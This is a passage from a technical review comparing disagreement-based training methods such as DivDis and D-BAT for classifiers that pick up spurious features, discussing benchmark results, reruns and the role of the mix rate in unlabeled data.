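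A likely reason is that standard CelebA doesn't have two rules that both fit the training labels well, for DivDis to separate. Under the group sizes given earlier, labeling every woman blond and every man non-blond is right on only 55% of the training images, while labeling everyone non-blond is right on 85%. A head that relied on gender alone would therefore fit the training labels badly, and the two parts of the loss would conflict. Lee and colleagues say that DivDis in general will not produce diverse heads when only one function can reach a low training loss. In Waterbirds, the background rule is right on 95% of the training images, so a second head can adopt it with little increase in training loss.

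Hair colour and gender are also related in the CelebA validation images, where 25% of women but only 2% of men are blond. If these were the target images, a head that correctly predicted hair colour and one that correctly predicted gender would not be statistically independent, so the loss would penalize them.

### D-BAT's scores are averages

Pagliardini and colleagues tested D-BAT on three synthetic datasets with complete correlation and three more natural ones. Each score is the average accuracy of the better of two models, and the spread is over three to six seeds:

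| Dataset | ERM | D-BAT |
|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 12.3% ± 0.7 | 90.2% ± 3.7 |
| Dominoes: digit and clothing | 52.9% ± 0.1 | 94.8% ± 0.3 |
| Dominoes: digit and vehicle | 50.0% ± 0.0 | 73.3% ± 1.2 |
| Waterbirds | 86.0% ± 0.5 | 88.7% ± 0.2 |
| Office-Home | 50.4% ± 1.0 | 51.1% ± 0.7 |
| Camelyon17 | 80.3% ± 0.4 | 93.1% ± 0.3 |

In colored MNIST, each of the ten digits has its own color in the source data, and the test digits have random colors. ERM learned the color and scored close to the 10% expected from guessing. The domino images show a zero or one above either clothing (a coat or dress) or a vehicle (a car or truck), and the lower picture is the intended feature. ERM again scored at or near chance. D-BAT's gains of 23 to 78 points are clear evidence that its second model learned a feature that ordinary training ignored.

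The car and truck version uses the same pairs as MNIST-CIFAR, on which DivDis scored a little over 75%. The two methods thus gave similar results, even though their losses were quite different and one used a shared backbone while the other used separate networks.

The selection rule made these tasks easier because the validation images have random colors or random digits, so one can tell from their labels which feature is intended. This is a fair test of whether D-BAT produces a good candidate, but someone with a large labeled set of this kind could train on it directly.

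D-BAT's 88.7% on Waterbirds is an average accuracy, which is a very poor guide to accuracy on the worst group. Waterbirds on land make up 642 of the 5,794 test images, or 11%. A classifier that got all of them wrong and everything else right would have an average accuracy of 88.9%, slightly above D-BAT's. D-BAT's worst-group accuracy was surely much better than zero, but the average can't show that. For the same reason, the 88.7% is not comparable with DivDis's 85.6%, which is a worst-group accuracy.

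The 0.7-point gain on Office-Home is within the spread between runs. This dataset has no planted spurious feature. The models were trained on product photographs and clip art of 65 kinds of object and tested on ordinary photographs. There may have been no useful second rule to find, or two models may have been too few to find one among so many classes.

### Camelyon17 and unlabeled data from different hospitals

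Camelyon17, the collection of tissue images from several hospitals, is the natural dataset on which both methods made large gains. DivDis reached 90.4% average accuracy, ahead of five other methods that use unlabeled images:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| DivDis | 90.4% ± 1.8 |
| Noisy Student | 86.7% ± 1.7 |
| CORAL | 77.9% ± 6.6 |
| FixMatch | 71.0% ± 4.9 |
| DANN | 68.4% ± 9.2 |
| Pseudo-labeling | 67.7% ± 8.2 |

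D-BAT's higher score of 93.1% isn't directly comparable with DivDis's, because D-BAT used unlabeled images from the test hospital, while Lee and colleagues used the official unlabeled validation set, which comes from a different hospital. When Pagliardini and colleagues used unlabeled validation images, D-BAT scored 88.8%, with a spread of 1.4 points. That is the closer comparison, and given the spreads it shows no clear difference between the methods. To choose the better classifier, DivDis also used fewer labels, a few queried ones, while D-BAT used a full labeled validation set.

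It's less clear which features the heads learned with the two methods on Camelyon17. Nobody has labeled a spurious feature in these images, so no one can check whether one head relied on, say, the color of a hospital's stain and the other on the shape of the cells. The gain could also come from training on more varied images or from choosing the better of two models.

### The 2025 rerun

Daniels and colleagues reran both methods on standard Waterbirds in 2025 and got much lower scores. They compared the two methods with ERM and with two versions of their own method, ACE. ACE makes heads disagree on only a chosen share of the target inputs, given by the number after its name.

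| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 84.7% ± 2.9 | 51.1% ± 10.2 |
| D-BAT | 60.2% ± 19.4 | 33.1% ± 23.4 |
| DivDis | 91.0% ± 3.2 | 67.7% ± 8.1 |
| ACE 0.1 | 88.9% ± 1.3 | 53.9% ± 12.8 |
| ACE 0.5 | 92.8% ± 0.4 | 70.9% ± 2.3 |

DivDis's accuracy dropped only in the worst group. Its average accuracy in the rerun was 91.0%, almost the same as the 90.7% in Lee and colleagues' grid at the setting they would have chosen by average accuracy. Its worst-group accuracy was 67.7%, compared with 81.0% at that setting. This 13-point difference hardly affects the average because the group has 642 images, so the difference is about 85 images, or 1.5% of the test set.

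Tuning probably explains part of this. Lee and colleagues chose their settings with target labels, and selecting by average instead of worst-group accuracy was enough to lower DivDis's score by 4.6 points. Daniels and colleagues tuned without target labels. They chose the disagreement weight on Waterbirds-CC, using the total loss on held-out source and target data, and kept that weight for standard Waterbirds. They also trained for only five epochs. Random variation matters too, because the gap of 13 to 18 points is about twice the spread between runs. For the same reason, ACE 0.5's 3.2-point lead over DivDis is weak evidence that it is better on this measure, though its results were more consistent.

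D-BAT's result needs a different explanation. Its average accuracy fell from 88.7% in Pagliardini and colleagues' study to 60.2% in Daniels and colleagues' study, while ERM's was nearly the same in both (86.0% and 84.7%), so the dataset and network can't be the main cause. The most obvious difference is the weight α on the agreement loss. Pagliardini and colleagues found 0.0001 best on Waterbirds, but Daniels and colleagues used 0.15, which is 1,500 times as large.

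The formula *p* = *s*/(*s* + α*u*) from the discussion of D-BAT's loss illustrates the possible effect. It gives the probability that model 2 assigns to the correct label when model 1 is certain of it. For simplicity, this example treats all images in a group as the same input. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the source data and 11.1% of the target data. With α = 0.0001, model 2 assigns their correct label a probability of 0.999. With α = 0.15, the probability is 0.41, so model 2 classifies them as landbirds. At this higher α, the probability of the correct label is 0.40 for landbirds on water and above 0.9 for the two common groups.

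A weight of 0.15 therefore does harm where model 1 has already learned something about the unusual images. If model 1 relied only on the background, the same weight would help, because disagreeing with it about a waterbird on land would give the right answer. Another experiment by Daniels and colleagues fits this account. When they trained one model on bird labels and the other on background labels, D-BAT's average accuracy rose to 89.6% and its worst-group accuracy to 50.3%. They suggest that the first model learned a cleaner version of the background rule, which gave the second a clearer rule to disagree with.

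Daniels and colleagues selected the disagreement weight by total validation loss, which may have favoured a large one. This loss counts agreement on target data at full weight, so a model can lower it by disagreeing, whether or not it has learned the intended feature. They found that this criterion worked very badly for D-BAT and switched to source accuracy to decide when to stop training, but they kept the weight. They also trained each D-BAT model for only half of the five epochs, compared with 300 epochs in the original experiments.

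D-BAT's first model is an ordinary ERM model, so the better of its two models should do about as well as ERM, but it did far worse. The shorter training may be responsible. The scoring may also have lowered the result, because Daniels and colleagues scored each method on recognizing both the bird and the background. If each model had to take one of the two tasks, the model assigned to birds may not always have been the better one at recognizing them.

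The rerun is therefore good evidence that D-BAT is fragile without target labels to tune it, which is the situation it is meant for. The rerun didn't repeat the original settings, so it doesn't show that the original results were wrong.

Baselines also vary widely on this dataset. ERM's worst-group accuracy on standard Waterbirds was 51.1% in the rerun, 60.0% in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, 64.9% in *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement* and 71.31% in *Annotation-Free Group Robustness*. In *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026), it ranged from 20% to 84% across runs with different settings on Waterbirds and CelebA. That study also excluded 33 of its 200 runs from the main analysis because their worst-group accuracy was below a set floor. Excluding such runs could change D-BAT's average a lot, since its spread of 23.4 points suggests that only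 some of its runs failed.

### Accuracy without group labels in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have continued to use Waterbirds and CelebA, and the best methods now do well on both. Their scores make sense only alongside the labels they need:

| Method | Group labels needed | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 90.6–91.4% | 88.9–89.3% |
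| Deep feature reweighting (DFR) | Validation | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| Just Train Twice | Validation | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| SAGE | None | 89.5% | 85.7% |
| DivDis, tuned on average accuracy | None | 81.0% | 55.0% |
| ACE 0.5 | None | 70.9% | – |

The figures for the first three methods come from comparison tables in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026), except that one end of each Group DRO range comes from *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026). Methods that use group labels for validation but not for training are still improving. *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) raises their average worst-group accuracy over several benchmarks from 83.9% to 87.0%.

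*SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) has the strongest result without any group labels. The method sorts the images of each class into clusters with CLIP, a network pretrained on images and captions, then fine-tunes an image generator to produce pictures typical of each cluster. It generates as many synthetic images as there are real ones, favouring the rare clusters. It trains an ordinary network on the combined data, then retrains the last layer on a balanced synthetic set, as DFR does with real images. The clusters match the hidden groups well, with a purity of 93.7% on Waterbirds and 98.2% on CelebA.

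Disagreement methods are no longer competitive on the standard benchmarks. SAGE beats DivDis by 8.5 points on Waterbirds and about 31 points on CelebA. It also needs no target labels, while DivDis needs some for tuning and for choosing a head. However, SAGE relies on two large pretrained models that DivDis doesn't use. Luo and colleagues review about a dozen methods for spurious correlations and mention neither DivDis nor D-BAT, which may be another sign that disagreement methods have fallen behind.

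SAGE can copy the cluster of 56 waterbirds on land in the standard training set, but Waterbirds-CC has no such cluster because its labels and backgrounds are completely correlated. Group DRO and Just Train Twice fail for the same reason. DFR did worse with 128 target labels than DivDis did with four. In *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement*, LfF fell from 79.1% on standard Waterbirds to 61.5% when the correlation was complete, and CVaR DRO fell from 73.1% to 58.0%. DivDis's 82.4% is well above both, but unlike them, it had unlabeled images of the missing combinations.

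Disagreement training is therefore still useful when the source data contain no counterexamples but unlabeled ones are available. It is hard to tell how large its advantage is today, because most recent work tests only the standard datasets. A fair test would give a current method the same unlabeled images and the same 16 labels. CLIP might well group those images by background without a disagreement loss, and a person could then label a few from each group.

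### Whether the benchmarks resemble real shifts

Waterbirds has one planted spurious feature with two values, and everyone who uses the dataset knows what the feature is. Even small changes to the dataset can reduce the accuracy of methods that do well on it. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, most methods lost a noticeable amount of worst-group accuracy when the mixture of species within the smallest group changed between training and testing, even though the groups themselves stayed the same.

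Across many models, higher accuracy on the training distribution usually goes with higher accuracy after a shift. Researchers have often taken this as a sign that harmful spurious correlations are uncommon outside datasets built to contain them, but *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that averaging can produce this pattern.

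They trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which shifted test examples each one classified correctly. An optimizer then searched for a large subset of those examples on which the models with higher source accuracy did worse. Such subsets turned out to be common but very uneven in size:

| Dataset | Shifted test examples | Largest subset where better source models do worse |
|---|---|---|
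| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 |
| Online comments (CivilComments) | 52,823 | 25,000 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 |
| Wildlife cameras (Terra Incognita) | 6,122 | 1,500 |
| Objects in different artistic styles (PACS) | 3,929 | 250 |

A search over so many examples could find such a subset by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues tested each subset on models that weren't used to select it. The pattern remained, though sometimes weaker, even when those models had a different type of architecture. Neither random subsets nor subsets of the most frequently misclassified examples showed the pattern, so difficult or mislabeled images alone don't explain it.

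This supports the motivation for disagreement training, because it suggests that rules that help on the source data but hurt elsewhere are common in natural data. It also shows how much easier Waterbirds is than the real problem, because in most of these datasets nobody can name the feature responsible. Salaudeen and colleagues tried describing the subsets with vision and language models and got no consistent answers. Without a named feature, there are no groups for calculating worst-group accuracy, and a person comparing two heads wouldn't know what to look for. The study did not include Waterbirds or CelebA, so it provides no direct evidence about scores on them.

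It does bear on the Camelyon17 results, which are averages over all the images from one hospital. D-BAT's 93.1% accuracy means it misclassified 6.9% of the images. If all of these were in the subset that Salaudeen and colleagues found, accuracy on that subset would be about 74% or 83%, depending on whether the test images came from hospital 4 or hospital 5. The high average therefore rules out a complete failure on the subset but not a serious one. Salaudeen and colleagues have published the subsets, so anyone with trained DivDis or D-BAT models could measure accuracy on them directly.

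## How the mixture of unlabeled cases decides what is learned

Bird and background conflict in about half of the Waterbirds-CC target images, which suits DivDis. They would conflict in only about 5% of unlabeled photographs collected like the standard Waterbirds training set.

Daniels and colleagues use the term "mix rate" for the proportion of target inputs on which the intended and spurious features imply different labels. Benoit and colleagues use the "spurious ratio", the proportion on which the two features imply the same label, which equals one minus the mix rate. If every cow in the target data stands on sand and every camel on grass, the mix rate is 1 and the spurious ratio is 0. In some of Lee and colleagues' experiments, the "mix ratio" instead describes how many conflicts the labeled source data contain.

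### One hundred target pictures

Suppose the target data are 100 pictures, half of cows and half of camels, with grass in half of them and sand in the other half. One classifier goes by the animal and the other by the background, and both are always 90% confident. The losses for this correct pair depend on the mix rate:

| Mix rate | Spurious ratio | Pictures on which the classifiers differ | Mutual information (DivDis) | Agreement loss (D-BAT) |
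|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 75 | 0.05 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50 | 0 | 0.96 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 25 | 0.05 | 1.34 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 10 | 0.14 | 1.56 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.22 | 1.71 |

D-BAT's loss is lowest at a mix rate of 1, where the classifiers disagree on every picture. Mutual information is lowest at 0.5, where knowing one classifier's answer doesn't help predict the other's.

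At other mix rates, some incorrect pair can have a lower disagreement loss than the correct one. At a mix rate of 0.1, the correct pair differs on 10 pictures. Two heads with evenly split predictions would have to differ on 40 more to be independent, but the remaining 90 pictures all show cows on grass or camels on sand, and the source labels already determine how to classify those. D-BAT's loss would keep falling until the models differed on all 90. In both cases, the disagreement term conflicts with the source labels.

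DivDis has another problem at a mix rate of 1, where the correct pair has the same mutual information as two copies of the background classifier. A pair that differs on an arbitrary half of the pictures scores better than both because its mutual information is lower. Daniels and colleagues show that D-BAT's loss, by contrast, is proper only at this mix rate.

At a mix rate of 0, the animal and background classifiers give the same answer on every target picture, so no disagreement loss can separate them.

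### Proposition 1: the best second boundary on the square

Benoit and colleagues prove a version of this for Lee and colleagues' square, where the source points fill the upper-left and lower-right quarters. The vertical axis is the intended boundary and the horizontal axis is the spurious one. They assume that ERM has found the horizontal axis as the first classifier, keep it fixed, and work out which straight boundary each loss would choose for the second. To compare the losses alone, they use DivDis-Seq, their version of DivDis that trains its classifiers one after another, as D-BAT does.

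At a mix rate of 1, the target points come only from the two quarters of the square that contain no source data. Benoit and colleagues then extend the target area into the other two quarters until it covers the whole square, which gives a mix rate of 0.5.

| Mix rate | D-BAT's second boundary | DivDis-Seq's second boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Vertical axis (intended) | Diagonal midway between the axes |
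| 0.5 | Horizontal axis with the classes swapped | Vertical axis (intended) |

The DivDis-Seq results follow from the fact that the horizontal rule gives every point in the upper half of the square the same class. A second boundary is therefore independent of that rule when it splits both the upper and lower parts of the target area in half. At a mix rate of 1, the upper part is only the upper-right quarter, which the diagonal splits in half. At 0.5, the upper part is the whole upper half, which the vertical axis splits in half.

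For a mix rate *m* between these values, the boundary moves sideways by (2*m* − 1)/*m* for each unit it rises. It misclassifies 25% of the full square at a mix rate of 1, 17% at 0.75 and 8% at 0.6, so a small excess of conflicts does little harm in this example. The proposition doesn't cover mix rates below 0.5, but the same formula turns negative there. With so few conflicts, the boundary would have to lean into the source quarters and misclassify labeled points to stay independent. An excess of conflicts doesn't force DivDis to make errors on its training labels.

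### Why D-BAT can choose a rule that gets every label wrong

D-BAT's second model is supposed to fit the source labels, so its solution at a mix rate of 0.5 seems impossible at first. The horizontal axis classifies every source point correctly, so swapping its classes misclassifies them all.

The proof assumes that both classifiers give each class a probability of either 0 or 1. If they agree on a target point, the agreement loss is −ln 0, which is infinite. At a mix rate of 0.5, the target points also cover the source quarters, so the only boundary with a finite agreement loss is the one that gives the opposite prediction to the horizontal axis everywhere. Benoit and colleagues conclude that this boundary is selected regardless of the source loss and the weight α.

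This conclusion holds only if the source loss is finite, as an error rate is. D-BAT uses cross-entropy, which is also infinite for a classifier that is certain of a wrong label. The reversed rule would then have an infinite loss too, so the comparison would not favor either rule.

Benoit and colleagues add that the result also holds for less certain classifiers if α is large enough. The formula *p* = *s*/(*s* + α*u*), introduced with D-BAT's loss, shows roughly how large α must be. At a mix rate of 0.5, each kind of source input is half as common in the target data as in the source data. If model 1 is certain of the correct label, a flexible model 2 gives that label a probability of 1/(1 + α/2), so it contradicts the label only when α is above 2.

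Their experiments on the square support this account. As the mix rate fell from 1 to 0.5, D-BAT's straight boundary rotated gradually from the vertical axis towards the reversed horizontal one. When they replaced the straight boundary with a small three-layer neural network, D-BAT found the intended rule only at a mix rate of 1 and misclassified source data at 0.75 and 0.5. DivDis-Seq fitted the source labels at all three mix rates.

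D-BAT can still work at a mix rate of 0.5. Pagliardini and colleagues chose the digits in their domino images at random, so about half of the target images had conflicting features, but D-BAT did far better than ERM on these images. They gave the disagreement term a weight of at most 1, for which the formula gives the correct source label a probability of at least 0.67. Benoit and colleagues used a weight of 5 in their main image experiments, which lowers that probability to 0.29. Proposition 1 therefore describes D-BAT when the disagreement term dominates, and a smaller weight can avoid the reversal.

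### Experiments with different mixtures

Benoit and colleagues varied the mix rate on MNIST-CIFAR and MNIST-Fashion, which pair digits with vehicles and clothing as the domino images do. They reversed the source data's pairing in a chosen share of the target images and kept it in the rest. The lower picture was the intended feature. They trained a small convolutional network and tested it on images in which digit and picture were unrelated. An oracle again picked the best hypothesis.

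On both datasets, D-BAT did best at a mix rate of 1, while DivDis and DivDis-Seq did best at 0.5. At other mix rates, accuracy was up to 30 percentage points lower. Every method's accuracy approached chance as the mix rate approached 0, as expected when the target data no longer distinguish the rules.

Benoit and colleagues tuned the weight on disagreement using labeled, balanced validation images that a real user would not have. Even so, neither a better weight nor extra hypotheses made up for an unsuitable mix rate. These results are consistent with D-BAT's good scores on the domino images, since D-BAT can work at a mix rate of 0.5 and still work better at 1. Daniels and colleagues later found the same preferred mix rates in averages over six datasets.

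The effect was much smaller on a version of CelebA in which the label is hair colour and gender is completely correlated with it in the source data. Average test accuracy was:

| Method | Mix rate 1 | Mix rate 0.5 | Mix rate 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-BAT | 84.6% ± 0.3 | 82.8% ± 0.2 | 74.6% ± 0.6 |
| DivDis-Seq | 84.8% ± 0.2 | 86.1% ± 0.1 | 73.2% ± 0.4 |

On this dataset, having conflicting cases matters more than having them in the ideal proportion. Each method scores best at the mix rate predicted for it, but changing the mix rate from 1 to 0.5 moves the scores by less than two points. DivDis-Seq also does as well as D-BAT at a mix rate of 1, which should favour D-BAT. Removing all the conflicts lowers the scores by 8 to 13 points compared with a mix rate of 0.5.

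These scores are averages, so they may not show larger changes in the smallest group. On the standard CelebA test set, a classifier that labeled everyone "not blond" would score 87%, above every figure in the table. The experiment also does not test values between 0 and 0.5, where naturally collected data seem most likely to fall.

### When conflicting cases are rare

People don't usually collect unlabeled data with a particular mix rate in mind. Photographs from farms and deserts will mostly show cows on grass and camels on sand, for the same reason the labeled ones did. A mix rate of 1 would require every picture to show a cow on sand or a camel on grass.

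The mix rate is also hard to measure. The error rate of a model that uses only the background equals the mix rate on the target data, but measuring that error requires target labels. The rate at which trained heads disagree is not a reliable estimate, because the loss directly influences it. DivDis heads with balanced predictions approach 50% disagreement if they become independent, even when the two features conflict in only 5% of the data.

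A person who already suspects that the background is the spurious feature could label a random sample for both animal and background. At a mix rate of 5%, a sample of 100 pictures would contain about five conflicts, though one to ten would be unsurprising. That sample would be enough to show that the data don't suit either loss, but not to measure the mix rate precisely. This check isn't possible if nobody knows what the spurious feature is.

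Rare conflicts also cause problems during training. With a mix rate of 1% and batches of 64 target inputs, 53% of batches contain no conflict. On those batches, the disagreement term can only push the heads apart on inputs whose labels the source data already determines, or push them towards an irrelevant difference. Giving the term a smaller weight limits the damage but also weakens its effect on the batches that do contain a conflict.

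A similar difficulty arises in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes agents trained on simulated levels, only some of which distinguish the intended goal from a substitute. When levels were drawn at random from a fixed mixture, agents in two environments pursued the wrong goal until about 10% of the levels distinguished the goals. In a third environment, 1% was enough. Those agents received rewards on the distinguishing levels, which is more information than unlabeled images provide. Because the threshold varied so much between environments, there is probably no universal minimum share of distinguishing cases for disagreement training either.

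Benoit and colleagues suggest two remedies. The first is to combine the DivDis and D-BAT losses in proportions that depend on an estimate of the spurious ratio. But both losses favor too much disagreement when conflicts are rare, so no mixture of the two would suit a mix rate of 5%. The second is to collect unlabeled data with the right ratio. That could work for someone who knows which combinations are missing, although someone who can find examples of them, such as cows on sand, can often label a few too. ACE instead lets the user set a lower bound on the mix rate.

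### Unequal classes

The mix rate alone doesn't determine whether two features are independent. In CelebA, where blond hair is associated with being a woman, the conflicting cases are non-blond women and blond men. They make up 49.8% of the test images, so the mix rate is almost exactly 0.5, but hair colour and gender are still related, as they are in the validation images.

Suppose a share *a* of the target inputs has one value of the intended feature and a share *b* has the matching value of the spurious feature. If the features are independent, the mix rate is

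*a*(1 − *b*) + *b*(1 − *a*).

In the CelebA test set, 13% of the people are blond and 61% are women, so the two features would be independent at a mix rate of 58%. If each feature were present in 10% of the inputs, the required rate would be only 18%. It is always 50% when at least one feature is evenly split, as the background is in the Waterbirds target images. DivDis's preferred mix rate of 50% is therefore a special case, and a user who aimed for it on unbalanced data could fail to make the features independent, which is the condition that matters.

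Hair colour and gender are close to independent in the CelebA test set, with mutual information of about 0.04 nats, so their dependence probably isn't the main obstacle for DivDis. The imbalance among the conflicting cases may be a greater obstacle. Non-blond women make up 98% of these cases, and blond men make up less than 1% of all the images. Both methods pool the target inputs in a batch, so a head can get most of the benefit of disagreeing by classifying non-blond women correctly, whatever it does with blond men.

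Worst-group accuracy includes both groups, however small. Daniels and colleagues define a separate mix rate for each kind of conflict, which would show this imbalance when the overall mix rate does not. The conflicts in the Waterbirds target data are less imbalanced, with about seven landbirds on water for every two waterbirds on land.

### Co-training on balanced and skewed data

An earlier method, from *Combining Diverse Feature Priors* (Jain, Tsipras and Mądry, 2021), also relied on unlabeled data that break a correlation, but it rewarded agreement. It trained pairs of models that were restricted to different kinds of features. One model received only the edges in an image, extracted with the standard Canny algorithm, which preserve shape but remove most of the colour. The other was a BagNet, a network that uses only small patches of an image and so relies on texture and colour.

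The method, called co-training, first trains each model on the labeled data. Each model then labels the unlabeled images, and its most confident labels go into a shared training set. Both models train on this set, and the process repeats with a growing share of the unlabeled images. Finally, an ordinary network trains on the combined labels. In self-training, the comparison method, each model learns only from its own predictions.

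Jain and colleagues used CelebA with gender as the label and hair colour as the spurious feature, the reverse of the usual task. The labeled images showed only blond women and non-blond men. In the main experiment, gender and hair colour were independent in the unlabeled data. In another, the unlabeled data had the same complete correlation as the labeled data, with 2,000 blond women and 2,000 non-blond men, so the mix rate was 0. Test accuracy was:

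| Training | BagNet | Edge model |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled data only | 69.35% | 80.90% |
| Self-training, independent features | 64.89% | 85.73% |
| Co-training, independent features | 91.44% | 89.64% |
| Self-training, mix rate 0 | 69.21% | 80.47% |
| Co-training, mix rate 0 | 76.52% | 82.17% |

With independent features, the BagNet scored about 27 points higher after co-training than after self-training. The edge model detected hair colour poorly, so it labeled many blond men correctly, and the BagNet could fit those labels only by using other features. The ordinary network trained at the end reached 91.99%. It classified about 87% of the non-blond women correctly, compared with 35% for a network trained on the self-trained BagNet's predictions.

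Self-training on the same images made the BagNet worse, because it labeled blond men as women and then trained on those wrong labels. Conflicting cases were therefore not enough, and the BagNet also needed labels from another source that did not depend on hair colour.

At a mix rate of 0, co-training still improved the BagNet by about 7 points. Jain and colleagues explain that the edge model sometimes mislabeled the unlabeled images, and because its mistakes were unrelated to hair colour, they discouraged the BagNet from relying on hair colour. The gain was much smaller than with independent features. The final network reached 78.53%, below the 80.90% the edge model achieved from labeled data alone.

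Unlabeled data that preserve the correlation can therefore help somewhat if one model already cannot use the spurious feature. Jain and colleagues built in that restriction because they knew the shortcut was colour. DivDis and D-BAT don't require anyone to identify the shortcut in advance, but they need conflicting cases in the target data to expose it.

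## Training without inputs from deployment

DivDis and D-BAT need unlabeled inputs on which the candidate features conflict, such as photos of cows in deserts. The obvious place to collect them is where the classifier will be used, but they may not be available when it is trained. Researchers have tried replacing them with inputs from another domain, generated images, and altered or specially chosen training images. An older method instead compares the models' gradients at the training inputs.

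### Inputs from another domain

D-BAT's error bound concerns the target data, but its training procedure accepts any unlabeled inputs. Pagliardini and colleagues therefore repeated several experiments with target data unlike the test data:

| Dataset | Substitute target data | ERM | D-BAT, inputs like the test inputs | D-BAT, substitute inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominoes: digit and clothing | Zeros and ones above any Fashion-MNIST items except coats and dresses | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
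| Dominoes: digit and vehicle | Zeros and ones above any CIFAR-10 pictures except cars and trucks, such as frogs and cats | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |
| Camelyon17 | Tissue images from the validation hospital | 80.3% | 93.1% | 88.8% |

With substitute inputs, D-BAT kept 86% of its gain over ERM on the clothing dominoes, 66% on Camelyon17 and 34% on the vehicle dominoes.

Substitute images can help a model learn to tell cars from trucks even if they contain no vehicles. Suppose model 1 uses only the digit and is 90% confident in its answer for a picture of a zero above a frog. On this picture, a copy of model 1 has an agreement loss of 1.71, while a model that uses only the lower picture and is unsure how to classify a frog has a loss of 0.69. The substitute images therefore penalize the digit rule. However, they also reward a useless kind of disagreement, because the loss is only 0.20 for a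 model that detects that the frog is neither a car nor a truck and reverses model 1's answer.

The clothing dominoes probably did better because the substitute items resemble the real ones. A pullover looks much like a coat, so a model that has learned to tell coats from dresses can classify it confidently. By contrast, the differences between frogs and cats have little to do with those between cars and trucks.

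In a similar test with colored digits, the source and test data contained only the digits 0 to 4, and the target data contained the digits 5 to 9 in random colors. D-BAT reached 90.1% and ERM 27.1%. On Office-Home, with artworks as target data, both methods scored 51.7%. This is weak evidence about whether artworks can replace images from the test domain, because D-BAT had hardly improved on ERM even with those images as target data.

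### Generated images

If no suitable images exist, a generator might produce them. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles* (Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2023) uses a diffusion model for this, in a method called DiffDiv. A diffusion model is a network that learns to remove noise from images and can then turn pure noise into a new image, one small step at a time.

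DiffDiv first trains a diffusion model on the source images, in which the features are completely correlated. It then generates 3,000 images and trains an ensemble to fit the source labels while disagreeing on the generated images. The method depends on the diffusion model sometimes generating combinations of features that are absent from the source images, such as a cow on sand when the source images show only cows on grass and camels on sand.

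How often a diffusion model generates new combinations of features depends on how long it trains. Scimeca and colleagues measured this on ColorDSprites, a set of simple colored shapes, using a classifier trained on every combination of features, and found three phases. Early on, many of the generated images had new combinations but did not yet look like the data. In the middle phase, which they call "originative", fewer images had new combinations, but the images were more realistic. Later, the model reproduced the training data almost perfectly, and new combinations became rare. The mix rate of the generated images therefore varies with training time, and the user can't set it directly.

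The middle phase lasted from about 10 to 100 epochs (passes through the data) on ColorDSprites, 450 to 800 on the face collection UTKFace, and 1,000 to 1,200 on CelebA. Training stopped at 1,200 epochs, so the CelebA interval may extend further. The right stopping point differs between datasets. Scimeca and colleagues suggest finding it by training ensembles on images from several stages and looking for high diversity with little loss of accuracy.

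Their main experiments used ensembles of 100 networks and five disagreement losses, including one adapted from DivDis. They counted a network as relying on a feature if it scored highest on test images in which only that feature predicted the label. Without disagreement training, all 100 networks relied on the same shortcut. The table gives the share that left it, with the range over the five losses:

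| Dataset | Shortcut | Left the shortcut, generated images | Left the shortcut, real uncorrelated images | Accuracy on correlated images, before | Accuracy on correlated images, with DiffDiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColorDSprites | Color | 4–11% | 1–16% | 100% | 76–92% |
| UTKFace | Ethnicity | 2–23% | 6–38% | 92% | 76–84% |
| CelebA | Pale skin | 0–9% | 0–14% | 86% | 65–86% |

Scimeca and colleagues write that the method is sufficient to remove dependence on shortcuts, but in every DiffDiv experiment at least 77% of the networks kept the shortcut. One good network could still be enough if someone can pick it out. On CelebA, the loss that moved the most networks away from pale skin also lowered average accuracy to 65%, on a task where guessing gives 50%. Some of the networks counted as having left the shortcut may have learned very little, because a network that scores near chance on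 every feature still scores highest on one of them.

Most networks still relied on the shortcut when real uncorrelated images replaced the generated ones, so the image generator isn't the main obstacle. With the loss adapted from DivDis, only 6%, 2% and 0% of the networks shifted away from the shortcut using generated images, and 14%, 6% and 0% using real ones.

Measures of how much the networks' outputs differed were almost always within 5% of each other for generated and real images. But on UTKFace, the best loss moved 23% of the networks with generated images and 38% with real ones. Similar diversity in outputs therefore doesn't guarantee a similar variety of features.

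Scimeca and colleagues still used real uncorrelated images to set DiffDiv's weight on disagreement. Someone who has only correlated data would need another way to choose that weight.

### Perturbed, difficult and blurred training images

An easier option is to make the target data from the training inputs. For a two-dimensional toy problem, Pagliardini and colleagues moved training points in small steps to wherever the two models agreed least, within a fixed distance of where the points started. Disagreement on these points was enough to give the second model a different decision boundary.

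The method was meant to find another feature, but it fails with images and deep networks. A change too small to see can alter a network's prediction, so it is nearly always possible to find one that makes two models disagree. The second model can then achieve a low agreement loss while relying on the same feature as the first.

Scalable Ensemble Diversification (SED), by Rubinstein and colleagues, leaves the images unchanged and concentrates on difficult ones. It applies D-BAT's agreement loss to the labeled training images, and gives each image the weight

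image's loss / (average loss in the batch)²,

where the loss is the cross-entropy of the whole ensemble. An image with twice the average loss gets twice the average weight. Dividing by the square also keeps the weights low early in training, when high losses say little about which images are difficult. If the average loss is 2, an image with a loss of 4 gets a weight of 1. If the average later falls to 0.5, an image with a loss of 1 gets a weight of 4. To save computation, SED compares only one random pair of models per batch and trains only the last two layers of a pretrained network.

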